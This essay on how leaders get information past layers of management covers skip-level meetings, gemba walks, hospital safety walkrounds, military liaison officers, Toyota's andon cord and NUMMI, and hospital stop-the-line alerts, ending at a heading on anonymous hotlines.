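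When an employee alone decides to bypass the boss, it usually comes across as a challenge. Jeffrey Kassing, who studies dissent at work, analysed questionnaires from about 150 employees who had gone around their bosses. The largest group, according to strategy+business' *Why Employees Break the Chain of Command*, had first taken the problem to the boss, who showed little interest or broke a promise. Others complained that the boss did the job badly, for instance in scheduling or appraisals, and a third group reported harassment, unethical conduct or abuse of company policy. All three groups found fault with the boss. Some employees also felt they had to play up how serious or unethical the matter was to justify breaking the chain of command.

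Employees who went around their supervisor often fared badly. In an earlier study by Kassing, which de Vries summarises in *Going around your boss* (2018), supervisors became irritated and sometimes retaliated by making the employee's working life a "nightmare". They reacted worst when they thought the employee was pursuing a personal interest. Some appreciated it when the issue was urgent and affected the whole organisation, but de Vries advises keeping the supervisor informed even then.

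A meeting to which the leader invites everyone is much less insulting to a manager than an uninvited visit, because attending implies nothing about the manager and the conversation can cover the build system, the office move and next year's plans as well as any grievance. Blacher offers this as one explanation for why the 25 managers were so relaxed. Other explanations are that software managers in America have had high pay and low unemployment, which makes anyone calmer about being bypassed, and that their companies may care less about rank than most.

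Being invited also changes what the leader hears. Kassing's employees had a definite complaint and had usually tried to settle it first. Most people in a routine half-hour with their boss's boss have no such complaint, and those who do may decide it is the wrong time to raise it. Invited meetings are therefore easier on managers partly because employees report less that would hurt them. A company that also wants to hear serious complaints probably needs a second route that employees can use when they choose. Kassing's findings led him to similar advice. *Challenging workplace situations provide fodder for communication research*, from ASU News, reports his view that clear and open access to higher levels lets employees raise concerns without jeopardising their relationship with their supervisor.

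An open-door policy lets employees go past their immediate supervisors, but it doesn't invite anyone in particular. Kuhlmey describes several such policies in American companies of the early 1980s. At COBE Laboratories, an employee could take a suggestion or criticism to a superior at any level, who had to listen, but the matter eventually returned to the employee's immediate supervisor. This brought in the supervisor's side of the story, though Kuhlmey thought there was still a real risk of reprisal. At IBM, which had had an open door since 1914, most complaints ended up with lower-level managers and few reached the chief executive.

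What the employee says matters as well as who asked for it. Blacher cites a 2025 study by Jaser in which employees who agreed with their manager's judgment when speaking to higher leaders strengthened the manager's case with those leaders. Those who contradicted the manager's decision about what to report upward damaged the relationship. For example, a manager who has asked three times for more testers may be glad when the engineers tell the director the same thing.

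Research on skip-level leaders in general can't yet settle much of this. *Leadership in Layers* (Schilpzand, Nerona and colleagues, 2025) reviews that research and sorts the findings into four groups: direct links between skip-level leaders and how employees fare, influence that passes through the direct supervisor, leader traits that strengthen or weaken other effects, and upward links between employees' traits and the leader's. Most of the studies don't establish causation. If employees in a division speak freely and its director often meets them, the meetings may have encouraged them to speak, or the director may enjoy visiting a division where people talk.

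### Getting facts instead of a performance

Managers in Blacher's survey liked skip-level meetings partly because their subordinates could impress someone important. This helps the subordinates, but it is also the main threat to the leader's goal of getting the facts. One manager who disliked the meetings said that the team would "only share things that make them look better". An employee with half an hour in front of the person who approves promotions has good reason to prepare a flattering account, much as a hospital ward may tidy up before an executive's visit.

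Leaving the bypassed manager out of the meeting removes one listener, but the more important one, the leader, is still there. The leader's choice of questions probably does more to bring out facts. "How are things going?" invites a polite answer, and "How is your manager doing?" invites either loyalty or revenge. "What were you waiting for last week?" is harder to answer with what the leader wants to hear, because it asks for a particular fact that the leader can check against the records and what others on the team say. It also keeps the conversation on the work, so the manager has less to fear from the meeting.

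Leaders need to watch whom they take seriously, because the person who has seen a problem, such as a cracked weld, is usually junior. In a study of 55 leaders and 214 employees, MacMillan et al. (2019) found that, among people they weren't close to, leaders showed more interest in warnings from those with high rank.

Employees will stop bringing a skip-level leader anything worth acting on if they expect the leader to do nothing. So the leader needs to deal with at least some of what they raise and tell them what happened, including when the answer is no. Blacher cites reports from 1974 and 1985 that skip-level meetings at the aerospace company Lockheed produced recommendations and savings worth more than the meetings cost. This at least suggests that employees will offer usable proposals when somebody acts on them.

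A director who hears that the release schedule is impossible and immediately moves the date has acted on one unchecked account and shown the whole team how to get around its manager. Blacher advises leaders to consult the manager before deciding anything in the manager's area. *The Skip-Level Meeting*, a guide for managers from Beyond the Bugs, warns that skip-level meetings can otherwise become a second reporting line or a recurring complaint session.

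A leader can also test whether people are being candid by asking about something the leader already knows. Suppose maintenance records show that a press broke down three times last month. If the leader asks six people who work at that press what slowed them down and none of them mentions the breakdowns, the leader should not take their silence about other problems as good news.

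## Leaders who go and look, or send someone to look

A director who doubts what six people have said about a press can go and watch it. The director can then see that an operator walks the length of the building for every box of parts, without anyone having to risk reporting it. But people often work differently with a director beside them, and a director can be in only one place at a time. Leaders of large organisations, especially armies, have therefore also sent trusted people to look on their behalf.

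### The gemba walk

*Gemba* is Japanese for the actual place, which in a factory means the shop floor. Gemba walks, in which leaders go there to watch and ask questions, come from the Toyota Production System, the carmaker's method of running its factories. According to Tucker and Singer (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, the purpose is to see a problem in its context, which makes it easier to solve.

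A manager on a gemba walk typically follows one piece of work, such as a door panel or a patient's medication, and asks what should happen at each step, what actually happens and why. By convention, the manager gives no orders on the spot. Suppose a director sees a welder waiting for parts and tells the team to put a second rack beside the bench. The team's manager may have removed that rack last month because forklifts kept hitting it, in which case the director has unknowingly overruled the manager. If the director instead asks why the welder is waiting and takes the question to the manager afterwards, the director will probably learn about the forklifts.

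On a ceremonial tour, the hosts choose the route, clean it and pick who will talk, so the visitor sees the place at its best. Unplanned visits have a different weakness. Tucker and Singer trace "management by walking around" to Hewlett-Packard, and Lean Journey's *Management by Wandering Around is Not a Thing*, a practitioner's blog post, contrasts unplanned wandering with systematic visits that employees expect. Employees can prepare for these visits, but it is hard to keep up a performance for a manager who watches the same process every week.

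Visits can also change how hard people work. In a field experiment reported in *Motivating through Managing by Walking Around* (Martinez-Jerez, Casas-Arce and Moran, 2019), a manager's visits to the branches of a Latin American bank raised sales productivity by 10%. That is a good reason to visit, but if some of the extra effort happens on the day of the visit, the manager sees a better branch than customers usually do.

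### A randomised test in American hospitals

Tucker and Singer ran the best-known test of such visits. They picked 92 American hospitals at random, then randomly chose 24 of them to carry out an 18-month programme starting in January 2005, which 20 completed. In each work area, such as an intensive care unit, four senior managers each watched a different process or person for 30 minutes to two hours. The plan also included an open meeting with the area's staff about safety. The senior managers then met the area's manager and some of the staff to discuss the problems, decide which to tackle and make someone responsible for each. A round took about three months, after which the senior managers moved to another area.

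Nurses rated whether quality and safety were improving in their work area, on a scale of 1 to 5, before and after the programme. The average fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in the 56 areas that had the programme and stayed at 3.8 in 138 areas of the same types at control hospitals. After Tucker and Singer adjusted for each area's starting point and type, and for the hospital's size, teaching status and finances, the areas with the programme scored 0.17 points lower than the controls, a statistically significant difference.

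People mostly remember the study for this negative average, but the changes in individual areas ranged from a fall of 2.25 points to a rise of 1.33. Ratings improved more where a larger share of the problems that staff solved were easy ones, which they could fix within 30 days, and where the hospital made a senior manager responsible for seeing more of the problems through. Solving the most serious and frequent problems made no visible difference, perhaps because areas had solved 88% of these on average, leaving little variation in which to detect an effect.

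Nobody assigned hospitals to these conditions at random. The result about easy problems comes from only 24 areas. Neither condition explained more than about a tenth of the variation, even together with the other factors in the analysis. A well-run hospital probably fixes things quickly and also has more contented nurses, whether or not its chief executive visits the wards.

The individual cases make Tucker and Singer's explanation more believable. In one ward, the chief operating officer watched nurses prepare medication in a room too small for two people and saw how awkward it was. Managers and staff agreed to move the work to a larger room, and the ward's rating rose from 3.6 to 4.7. In one emergency department, the manager spent the whole meeting getting staff to score problems by priority, which left no time to discuss solutions, and the rating fell from 4.4 to 3.0. In another, 13 of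 the 22 listed problems were faults that managers had found in the staff, such as unwashed hands and an unlocked cabinet, and nine of the solutions were to "educate staff". That department's rating fell from 2.9 to 1.9.

Before a visit, a nurse can suppose that the chief executive doesn't know how late the laboratory results arrive. If nothing changes after the visit, the nurse learns that the chief executive knows and did nothing. The employees Detert and Treviño studied also suspected that skip-level leaders could act but wouldn't bother, and a visit without follow-up confirms that suspicion.

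The ratings may instead have fallen because nurses who had spent months listing hazards noticed more of them, even if their area was no more dangerous than before. The hospitals refused to share their figures on safety incidents, so the study cannot show whether patients were any worse off.

### Safety walkrounds elsewhere

Hospitals usually call these visits safety walkrounds. *The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes* (Thomas, Sexton and colleagues, 2005) reports an earlier trial that randomly divided 23 units of a 711-bed teaching hospital in Texas. Executives visited 11 of the units three times each, about a month apart. They asked about near misses and what was likely to harm the next patient, and heard about frayed electrical cords on beds, illegible medication orders and staff using oxygen tanks wrongly while moving patients. The hospital dealt with eight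 of the twelve main themes before the researchers surveyed staff again.

On a 100-point scale of attitudes to safety, nurses in the visited units then averaged 78.3, almost the same as the 77.9 in the other units. The 85 nurses who had taken part in a visit scored 81.0, compared with 74.9 for nurses in the other units who had not. But the visits took place in the daytime, so this partly compares day shifts with night shifts. The executives had asked everyone who came to tell two colleagues about the session, but any benefit doesn't seem to have spread far.

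Other results are mixed, and the successful programmes may be easier to find. Tucker and Singer describe a group of seven hospitals that introduced walkrounds. Only two kept them going for three years, and those two reported better attitudes to safety. Nobody reported what happened at the other five. At a US veterans' hospital, attitudes worsened on two units that had visits but improved or held steady on two that didn't. *Impact of leadership walkarounds on operational, cultural and clinical outcomes* (Foster and Mazur, 2023) reviewed the research and reached favourable conclusions about how hospitals ran and how staff felt. However, only one of its twelve studies looked at clinical outcomes, according to *Leadership walkarounds improve operational, cultural outcomes*, AONL's summary for nurse leaders.

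The newest study, *Changes in Patient Safety Culture Alongside Leadership WalkRounds in Shaqra General Hospital* (Almohanna and Alharbi, 2026), covers a Saudi hospital with about 150 beds that began formal walkrounds in January 2025. The share of positive answers in a staff survey rose from 69.4% in August 2023 to 78.5% in August 2025. But the hospital had also gained accreditation and run a separate programme of incident reviews, and the survey's response rate had risen from 37% to 68%. The study had no control group, so it is unclear how much the walkrounds contributed.

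Their record of what happened after the visits is more informative. In six months, 27 rounds raised 140 issues. The hospital's patient safety department classified 51 follow-up actions by strength, where a strong action changes the system and a weak one relies mainly on staff remembering or following a rule. It rated 12 as strong, 32 as intermediate and 7 as weak. Almohanna, who coordinated the walkrounds, helped review these ratings, so they may be a little generous. Staffing and the pace of work remained the lowest-rated subject in the survey and did not clearly improve. Hiring more people depended on the ministry, so no leader on a walkround could have fixed the staffing problem.

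### The directed telescope

A chief executive can visit every ward of a hospital in a few months, but a general whose army covers a hundred miles of front cannot see it all, and by the next day the situation has changed. The traditional answer, which the historian Martin van Creveld called the "directed telescope", is to send trusted officers past the chain of command to look at whichever part of the army the commander wants to see. *The Directed Telescope* (Griffin, 1985), a US Army study, traces the practice from Alexander the Great to Israel's wars of 1967 and 1973.

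Napoleon read his commanders' routine reports but found them short of detail and often biased about morale and leadership, so he kept a group of aides to check them. He told one, Lebrun, to visit a corps and report on its commander, infantry, artillery, supply wagons, stores and hospitals, and on "the rumors circulating in and around the corps". Generals among the aides took the larger missions, and younger officers took more limited ones.

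Field Marshal Montgomery, who commanded an army group in north-west Europe in 1944 and 1945, usually had six to eight liaison officers, most of them majors who had seen combat. After the morning briefing they set off for different parts of the front, where they could go anywhere and question any commander. Montgomery told one of them to find out exactly how far forward a unit's patrols were, how much ammunition it really had, how many casualties it had taken, and what its commander had done that day and planned for the next. The officers reported to Montgomery in person every day, and he questioned them hard.

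Winston Churchill watched one of these sessions and valued it as a cross-check on the reports from the different headquarters, which is the use Downs recommended for any bypass. Most of the liaison officers did not want a military career, so they had less reason than an ambitious officer to please Montgomery or the generals they visited.

Generals did not always welcome these officers. Montgomery might send a major to ask a division commander why the division was moving so slowly. French commanders had more to fear in the First World War, when many lost their posts after adverse reports from the liaison officers of the commander-in-chief, Joffre. Phantom was a British regiment whose patrols radioed news from the front to higher headquarters. One American commander asked his Phantom officer, "What the hell are you doing here?", and American units in Normandy sometimes took the regiment's officers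 for spies.

Phantom tried to calm such fears by requiring its officers to send only facts, not their own conclusions, and to name the source of each message, usually a staff officer or the commander of the unit they were visiting. General Patton's Third Army went further. Its patrols radioed army headquarters directly, but a division's operations officer or another responsible officer had to approve each message first. This let the division correct mistakes, but it also made the patrols a weaker check on the division, because an officer whose division is in trouble can tone down a patrol's message as easily as an official report.

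Resentment faded as divisions found the patrols useful, and by the end of the war some were asking for patrols to accompany their attacks. Corps headquarters, which sat between the divisions and the army, had more to complain about, because Patton's messages bypassed them and the army consistently knew more than they did. After the war, General Eisenhower praised such services but warned that they could damage relations between commanders at different levels if not handled carefully.

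Griffin concludes that the value of directed telescopes far outweighed their problems and that abuses were the exception. But the evidence comes mostly from successful generals, and Griffin chose cases partly by what sources the college library held. Griffin also says that commanders sometimes lost battles because they took their observers' word at face value, but gives no examples. Observers' reports need checking as much as any other information that bypasses the layers, and Montgomery checked them by questioning his observers hard.

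### When the leader starts giving orders

Napoleon's aides took hours or days to get back to him, so by the time he had the facts it was usually too late to interfere in small matters. Later inventions removed that delay. In Vietnam, senior American officers could circle over a firefight in a helicopter and direct small units by radio, bypassing the officers in between. McGrath (2006), in *Crossing the Line of Departure*, a history of command in mobile warfare, distinguishes the technology of command from the technique, meaning how commanders organise themselves to use it. The helicopter gave officers a better view, but they had no technique for holding back from interfering.

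Abel, a US Coast Guard lieutenant writing in 1990, collected cases from higher up. During the *Mayaguez* crisis of 1975, when Cambodian forces seized an American ship, President Ford directed the warning shots of a single aircraft. Donald Rumsfeld, as defence secretary, once used a microphone in the Pentagon to direct a Navy boat in Beirut, until a junior officer at the back of the room shouted, "You can't do that!" The officer knew the harbour and realised, as any sailor there would have, that Rumsfeld's course would take the boat into shallow water at low tide.

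Abel also blames White House micromanagement for much of the failure of Rolling Thunder, President Johnson's bombing of North Vietnam, and credits President Nixon's restraint for the greater success of the later Linebacker raids. This comparison is weaker than the Beirut story. By 1972 American aircraft had laser-guided bombs, and North Vietnam was mounting a conventional invasion that needed far more supplies, so the later raids would probably have done better under either president.

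Commanders who expect orders from above may stop deciding for themselves. In 1980, American forces set out to rescue hostages from Iran, but too many of their helicopters broke down on the way for them to continue. The commander on the spot had the authority to call off the mission and clear criteria for doing so, but still felt obliged to ask permission. Abel also worried that officers who never make low-stakes decisions will later make beginners' mistakes when the stakes are high.

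By 2001, headquarters could watch a war on live video. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reach-Forward* (2002) describes how the American headquarters in Florida often approved or refused individual air strikes in Afghanistan. General Franks, who commanded it, admitted that his forces may have watched one convoy for three and a half hours before striking it. In another case, the Taliban leader was thought to be in a compound, but approval to hit it came only after the vehicles around it had left. The video was sharp but showed only a tiny part of the battlefield, and it left out much of what commanders nearer the war had to consider, such as the weather and whether a runway was free.

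This kind of control also takes too much time in a larger war. In the 1991 Gulf War, aircraft often hit more than 1,000 aim points in a day. A commander who spent five minutes on each would need about 83 hours to approve one day's bombing.

But slow approval can save lives. Franks pointed out that humanitarian convoys used the same Afghan roads as the Taliban. During the 1999 Kosovo war, the air operations centre withheld permission to strike after a drone's video showed a civilian tractor near a Serbian armoured vehicle. The magazine belongs to an association that supports the US Air Force, and Abel was a serving officer, so both had reason to favour the people on the spot. Cases in which a distant commander prevented a disaster are also harder to find, because there was no disaster to report.

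Abel's main remedy is for top leaders to keep only a short list of decisions for themselves and leave the rest to commanders in the field. The list would include decisions such as the use of weapons of mass destruction or the first use of force against a country at peace with America. Leaving the other decisions to commanders means choosing them well, giving them the training and information they need, resisting the urge to step in, passing instructions through every level of the chain and accepting that some people will make mistakes.

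Abel also wants field commanders to keep their superiors well informed, reasoning that a leader who can follow events is less tempted to take over. Afghanistan is evidence against this, because the Florida headquarters had an unusually good picture of the war and interfered more. Abel's own example doesn't fit the theory well either. Vice Admiral Metcalf, who commanded the invasion of Grenada in 1983, sent so many situation reports that his superiors were too busy reading them to give him many orders. The reports protected Metcalf from interference by overloading his superiors, which is different from keeping them well informed.

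A better rule is to let facts skip layers on the way up but send orders down through every layer. Tucker and Singer's hospital programme worked roughly this way. Senior managers went to the wards themselves but decided what to do in a meeting that included the area's manager. A general who sees lorries on live video can ask the brigade commander about them and leave the decision to the commander. The rule needs an exception for immediate danger, because an executive who sees a nurse about to give a patient the wrong drug should say so at once.

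## The andon cord: letting any worker raise an alarm or stop the line

An executive on a gemba walk catches only the mistakes they happen to see. A car plant usually has more than 500 workstations, so Toyota relies on the people working at them to raise the alarm. *The triumph of lean production*, a BBC report (Schifferes, 2007), describes how Laura Wilshire, who worked at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, noticed a badly fitted seat belt on a Camry and pulled the andon cord. Her five teammates gathered round, and they soon saw why the fitting would not screw in properly and fixed it. The cord is named after a Japanese word for a paper lantern because pulling it lights a lamp.

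### One pull, step by step

Toyota set out the procedure in a 1992 booklet, which Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes. A worker who notices anything abnormal pulls an overhead rope or pushes a button. This lights a numbered lamp on a large board, the andon, so that everyone can see which station needs help. The line keeps moving while a supervisor hurries to the station and helps correct the problem. If the problem isn't fixed when the line reaches the next "fixed position", the point at which everyone has finished one complete job, the line stops.

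When a worker pulls the cord, the team leader, an hourly worker in charge of a small team, usually comes. Shook, who trained American staff for Toyota in the 1980s, writes in *How to Change a Culture* (2010) that management promises the leader will arrive within the job cycle, the time a worker has to finish the job on one car, which is about a minute.

Suppose a worker sees a cracked weld and pulls the cord 20 seconds into a 60-second cycle, and the leader arrives 10 seconds later. If the repair takes 25 seconds, the line never stops. If it takes 90 seconds, the line stops at the end of the cycle for 60 seconds, whereas a cord that halted everything at once would have stopped it for 100. Waiting until the end of the cycle also lets the other workers finish their current jobs before the line stops.

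Taiichi Ohno, the engineer who did most to build Toyota's production system, cared more about how people responded to an alarm than about the equipment. A colleague once asked him how to define standard work for support staff, who can't know when or where the next problem will come. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026) gives his answer, which his former colleague Takehiko Harada recorded: "Once the andon flashes, start moving; go fix the problem." Harada warned managers not to give team leaders ordinary production work when no lamp was lit, since a leader who is fitting parts will arrive late. Between calls, the leader should trace the causes of earlier problems and try to prevent them from recurring.

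Ohno expected the number of stops to rise before it fell. Gemba Academy summarises his advice as first making it easy for workers to stop the line, so that frequent stops push managers and engineers to remove the causes. Lean Enterprise Institute's *The Birth of Lean* (2009) includes the advice that workers should also stop the line when they are exhausted, not only when they find a faulty part, so that somebody looks for a better posture or a fairer rotation of jobs. Painting is an exception, because a paint line can't simply halt partway.

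### In what sense the cord is a bypass

The andon cord is an unusual skip-level channel because the worker's immediate superior is the first to respond. Unlike an ordinary report to the boss, it still bypasses that superior, because other people also learn of the problem and the worker can decide to stop the line.

Everyone sees the lamp light at the same moment, so the team leader can't leave the call out of a summary or describe it as a finishing issue. Senior managers also see the totals. *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler, 1992) reports that the vice president for manufacturing at the California plant Toyota ran with General Motors could say roughly how many times a day workers pulled the cord and how many minutes the line stood still. But the signal shows only where and when a worker pulled the cord. An explanation of what went wrong, and why, still has to be passed up through the layers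 of management.

The cord also changes what happens if managers do nothing. On a traditional line, production continues until a worker persuades a supervisor to stop it. Once a Toyota worker has pulled the cord, the line stops unless the leader pulls it again. The leader can still overrule the worker, but has to come to the station and take responsibility for letting the car move on.

Ford had a version that bypassed the line managers more completely. A 1931 book that Lean Blog cites describes how workers at its River Rouge complex could stop the conveyor with an overhead cord, which lit a numbered lamp in a control room. The control-room operator recorded the place and length of every stop, and the company sent a mechanic if a stop lasted more than two minutes. Toyota executives studied River Rouge in 1950, and Toyota seems to have put up its first andon lights around 1957, but nobody has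 shown that it copied the idea. Toyota also had its own precedent, a loom that stopped itself when a thread broke, which Sakichi Toyoda, the father of Toyota's founder, developed in 1896.

### When stopping pays

Let *S* be the cost of stopping the line, *R* the cost of repairing the fault later, and *q* the chance that the alarm is real. Stopping costs *S* whether or not there is a fault. Carrying on costs *R* only if the alarm is real, so it costs *qR* on average. Stopping is therefore cheaper on average when *qR* > *S*, or *q* > *S*/*R*. The same comparison applies to an AI worker that pauses to ask for help.

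In a study of General Motors' decline, Helper and Henderson (2016) put the profit lost by stopping the line for a popular model at up to $10,000 a minute. If a loose piece of trim would cost $300 to fix in the repair bay, stopping for a minute isn't worth it even when the fault is certain, so a manager who tells workers to keep the line running and fix the car later may be right about that car.

The result changes when the fault repeats. In Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026), an anonymous commenter describes a welding gun that failed and went unnoticed for a couple of hundred vehicles. At $300 each, 200 repairs would cost $60,000, so a one-minute stop saves money on average if the alarm has more than a one-in-six chance of being real.

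Most alarms may be less reliable than that. If one in ten is real, ignoring an alarm costs $6,000 on average and stopping at once costs $10,000, so ignoring them all would be better. Toyota's procedure avoids this choice by having a leader check before the line stops. Suppose the leader can always tell a real fault from a false alarm and can fix half of the real faults within the cycle. The line then stops for only one alarm in twenty, at an average cost of $500 per alarm. Even if each visit costs another $10, calling the leader saves money when as few as one alarm in 5,000 is real.

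Workers can therefore reasonably call the leader on a faint suspicion, as long as the leader needs much better evidence before letting the line stop. The leader can see the car and vets the call in under a minute. Leaders sometimes misjudge and can't answer two calls at once, so the real threshold for calling is higher than one in 5,000, but probably still far below one in six.

Leaving defects to be repaired later can also stop the line. In July 2024 Carlos Tavares, then chief executive of the carmaker Stellantis, told analysts that too many of its American vehicles needed rework. When the backlog gets bad enough, he said, the company has to halt the whole plant until it has dealt with the faulty vehicles.

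The worker holding the cord bears neither *S* nor *R*, however. According to Lean Blog's article on the booklet, a pull immediately lights a lamp and brings a supervisor, while a missed fault turns up later, somewhere else, and isn't traced to anyone. In 1995 Shook watched a worker at a Detroit assembly plant attach the wrong part to a car and notice only after the car had moved on. The worker had no cord and no team leader nearby. The only button was about 30 paces away, and it would have stopped the entire line and brought an angry supervisor. The worker did nothing, and Shook believed nobody else ever found out. Stopping the line for one wrong part might not have been worth the cost, but calling for help would have been, and the plant had no way to do that.

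### NUMMI

General Motors closed its plant in Fremont, California, in 1982. It reopened in 1984 as New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), a joint venture in which Toyota ran the factory and GM sold most of the cars. About 85% of the workers it hired had worked at the old plant, and the same union represented them. According to Shook, GM managers asked whether Toyota really meant to give these workers the right to stop the line, and Toyota replied that it meant to give them the obligation to stop it.

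Adler's study reports figures for the old plant, NUMMI in its first years, and Takaoka, the Toyota factory in Japan that NUMMI was modelled on.

| | GM Fremont | NUMMI | Takaoka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly workers' time per car, adjusted for differences in product and equipment | 24.2 hours | 16.3 hours | 15.5 hours |
| *Consumer Reports* reliability index (higher is better) | 2.6–3.0 | 3.6–3.8 | 3.8–4.0 |
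| Absence | 20–25% | 3–4% | Not given |
| Formal grievances | Over 700 unresolved at closure | About 30 filed in four years | Not given |

The vice president for manufacturing estimated about 100 pulls a day on the final assembly line and about 30 minutes of stoppage per shift. That is around 50 pulls in each of two shifts, with the line stopped for some 6% of an eight-hour shift. A Learning Day's *Joe and Tetsuro Toyoda* (2017) retells a story in which pulls rose from about ten a day to 100 within a month, after a Toyota executive bowed to a worker and apologised for not having explained the cord's importance to the managers. The final number fits the vice president's estimate, but the same account gives the old plant an absence rate of 45%, about twice what Adler and Shook report, so the story may have been embellished.

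No one can say how much of NUMMI's success came from the cord, because Toyota also let teams design their own jobs, rotated workers between tasks, kept only about two days' stock of parts and built a car whose design had already gone through production in Japan. Many of the workers had been unemployed for two years and feared losing their jobs again. Shook calls the cord the best example of how the plant's culture changed, but he had helped bring Toyota's methods there.

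Job security probably made workers more willing to pull the cord. In 1987 and 1988 NUMMI ran at less than 65% of capacity but laid off no shop-floor workers. It sent surplus workers to training and improvement projects instead. Workers who exposed a problem therefore had less reason to fear that fixing it would eliminate their jobs.

A faster pace of work probably also produced more calls for help. Engineers at the old plant designed jobs to fill about 45 seconds of each minute, while NUMMI aimed for 57. That left workers about three spare seconds instead of 15 to fix a small fault before they had to ask for help. *'This American Life' on Auto Workers*, in the labour publication Labor Notes, argues that the system made jobs more repetitive and stressful. Most of the workers Adler interviewed, including critics of NUMMI, still preferred it to the old plant.

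### Why the cord was hard to copy

GM could study NUMMI whenever it liked, yet it took more than twenty years to adopt Toyota's methods consistently. One vice president ordered a manager to photograph every square inch of the plant and make another GM factory look the same. GM installed cords in some factories, but Helper and Henderson quote a former GM executive who said workers there "got yelled at when they pulled it". Some plant managers thought workers would pull the cord whenever they wanted a break.

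Helper and Henderson argue that the cord depends on an understanding that no written contract can spell out, because nobody can list in advance every situation in which a worker at any of 500 stations ought to pull it. Management has to trust workers to use their judgment with a switch that is very expensive to pull, and workers have to trust managers to treat an honest mistake as one. GM had given its workers little reason for this trust. In 1984 it proposed a contract built around teams and joint problem solving, and then a leaked memo suggested that it planned to use the contract to cut jobs. The GM plant at Van Nuys, which introduced parts of NUMMI's system, improved much less than NUMMI and soon closed. Lean Blog (2015) points out that workers there faced a system that might make a quarter of them redundant.

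Ford's attempt failed for a more mundane reason. Before opening its new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, it spent a couple of years working with former Toyota staff and created team leaders to answer the cord. According to Lean Blog's *Did Ford’s Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?* (2026), the finance department found that a sister plant without team leaders had similar output and quality, and Ford abolished the role. A team leader waiting for a call looks like a waste of money, as Downs said of bypasses in general.

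A plant can keep the cord even when nobody is free to answer it. A logistics employee at Hino, a truck maker in the Toyota group, wrote in 2019 that team leaders at its West Virginia plant were usually covering someone else's station and weren't really available to help. If nobody answers, a worker either lets the fault go or stops the line for something a leader could have fixed in twenty seconds.

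### What a low count means

In 2007, Schifferes reported that workers at Toyota's Georgetown plant pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, while workers at Ford's Dearborn plant pulled it twice. He blamed the difference on generations of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. Dearborn probably had far more than a thousandth of Georgetown's faults, so its workers were probably leaving many unreported.

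The exact ratio is uncertain. Gemba Academy cites a Toyota virtual tour that put the Kentucky plant's total at 5,000 pulls a day, more than ten times the BBC's figure. The two figures may count different things, since workers also pull the cord when they run short of parts. By either figure, Toyota's workers pulled the cord far more often.

The number of cord pulls equals the number of faults workers notice multiplied by the share they report, so it can fall for good or bad reasons. Suppose inspectors at the end of the line find every fault that workers didn't report by pulling the cord.

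| | Pulls for real faults | Faults found at the end | Total faults | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 80% |
| Plant B | 40 | 10 | 50 | 80% |
| Plant C | 40 | 960 | 1,000 | 4% |

A director who sees only the first column will rank plants B and C equal, and both well ahead of A. The end-of-line inspection shows the difference between B and C, as spot checks do for a reporting line that brings few reports. In Gemba Academy's paraphrase, Ohno said that a line that never stops is either extremely good or extremely bad.

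NUMMI itself had this problem. Its vice president for manufacturing took the gradual fall in cord pulls and stoppage time as a sign of better quality. But Bob Silva, a team leader and union critic, told Adler that group leaders, one level further up, were pulling the cord again to restart the line, sometimes without finding out why the worker had called. Silva guessed that people upstairs were tracking who caused the downtime and pressuring the group leaders. If so, the count that bypassed the group leaders gave them a reason to suppress the calls. Adler's later interviews suggested that the problem was temporary, and the plant's cars continued to do well in customer surveys, which supports the vice president's reading over the longer run.

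The most recent evidence from car plants is informal. In 2026 Mark Graban, the consultant who writes Lean Blog, read about sixty anonymous reviews by workers at three Ford plants, most of them from the previous two years. One worker in Louisville wrote in December 2025 that only numbers mattered and "The line doesn't stop." Graban says the sample is too small and unsystematic to show how the plants operate. Former Ford staff told him that openness about problems had improved under Alan Mulally, chief executive from 2006 to 2014, and had since slipped back, but nearly all his contacts among Ford's former lean specialists had left between 2003 and 2008. Graban is also writing a book arguing that tools like the cord don't work without the right culture, and he acknowledges that he expected to hear this story.

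### Stopping the line in a hospital

Virginia Mason, a medical centre in Seattle, adapted Toyota's method in 2002. An employee who thinks something has harmed a patient, or could, stops any activity that might do further harm and files a patient safety alert. *Alert system helps stop error before it harms* describes how staff file these alerts through a 24-hour hotline or online. A patient safety specialist responds and, if the patient is at risk, starts an investigation immediately.

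This bypasses more of the hierarchy than the factory cord does, because the first responder is a specialist and not the nurse's own superior. The specialist vets the alarm and doesn't depend on the ward looking good. But a specialist from elsewhere in the hospital will usually take longer to arrive than a team leader standing a few metres away, and will know less about the ward.

Stopping also makes sense much more often in a hospital than in a car plant. Checking the label before an injection takes a nurse a minute or two, while injecting the wrong drug can kill, so the pause is worthwhile even when the chance of a mistake is tiny. A full investigation takes far more time and effort than a pause, so the specialist's first judgment matters.

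Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases* reports that staff filed the 50,000th alert in September 2014 and were averaging a record 879 a month by the end of that year. That is about two and a half times the average over the twelve years since 2002, which was roughly 340 a month. The share of staff who answered the hospital's safety survey rose from 16% in 2004 to 88% in 2013.

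The hospital welcomed the increase in alerts and set a goal of 1,000 a month, whereas NUMMI's vice president had welcomed a fall in pulls. Either reaction can be right. In a hospital where staff used to hide mistakes, more alerts probably mean more staff are speaking up, and the rise in survey answers fits that explanation. But an increase in mistakes could also produce more alerts, and staff may file trivial ones to reach a target. An early account mentions five specialists monitoring the hotline. If there were still five in 2014, each would have had to assess about six new alerts a day, including weekends.

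Malpractice claims against the hospital fell after it introduced the alerts. This is a better sign than the number of alerts, because the staff who file alerts don't decide whether a patient sues. But Virginia Mason was applying Toyota's methods throughout the hospital in the same years, so the drop can't be credited to the alerts alone. Most of these figures also come from the hospital's own staff or its training institute, which have an interest in the system's reputation. The hospital's leaders thought well enough of the alerts to extend them after a merger. *Washington health system scores high in safety and quality* reports that the combined health system was introducing them at its other hospitals.

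## Anonymous reporting lines

An anonymous reporting line, or hotline, lets employees report a problem without giving their names, to people outside their manager's part of the organisation. An andon cord isn't anonymous, because a lamp shows everyone which station called. A worker who has found a cracked weld usually won't mind that, but a clerk who thinks the finance manager is stealing probably will, especially as the manager might be the one who answers the call.

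### One report, step by step

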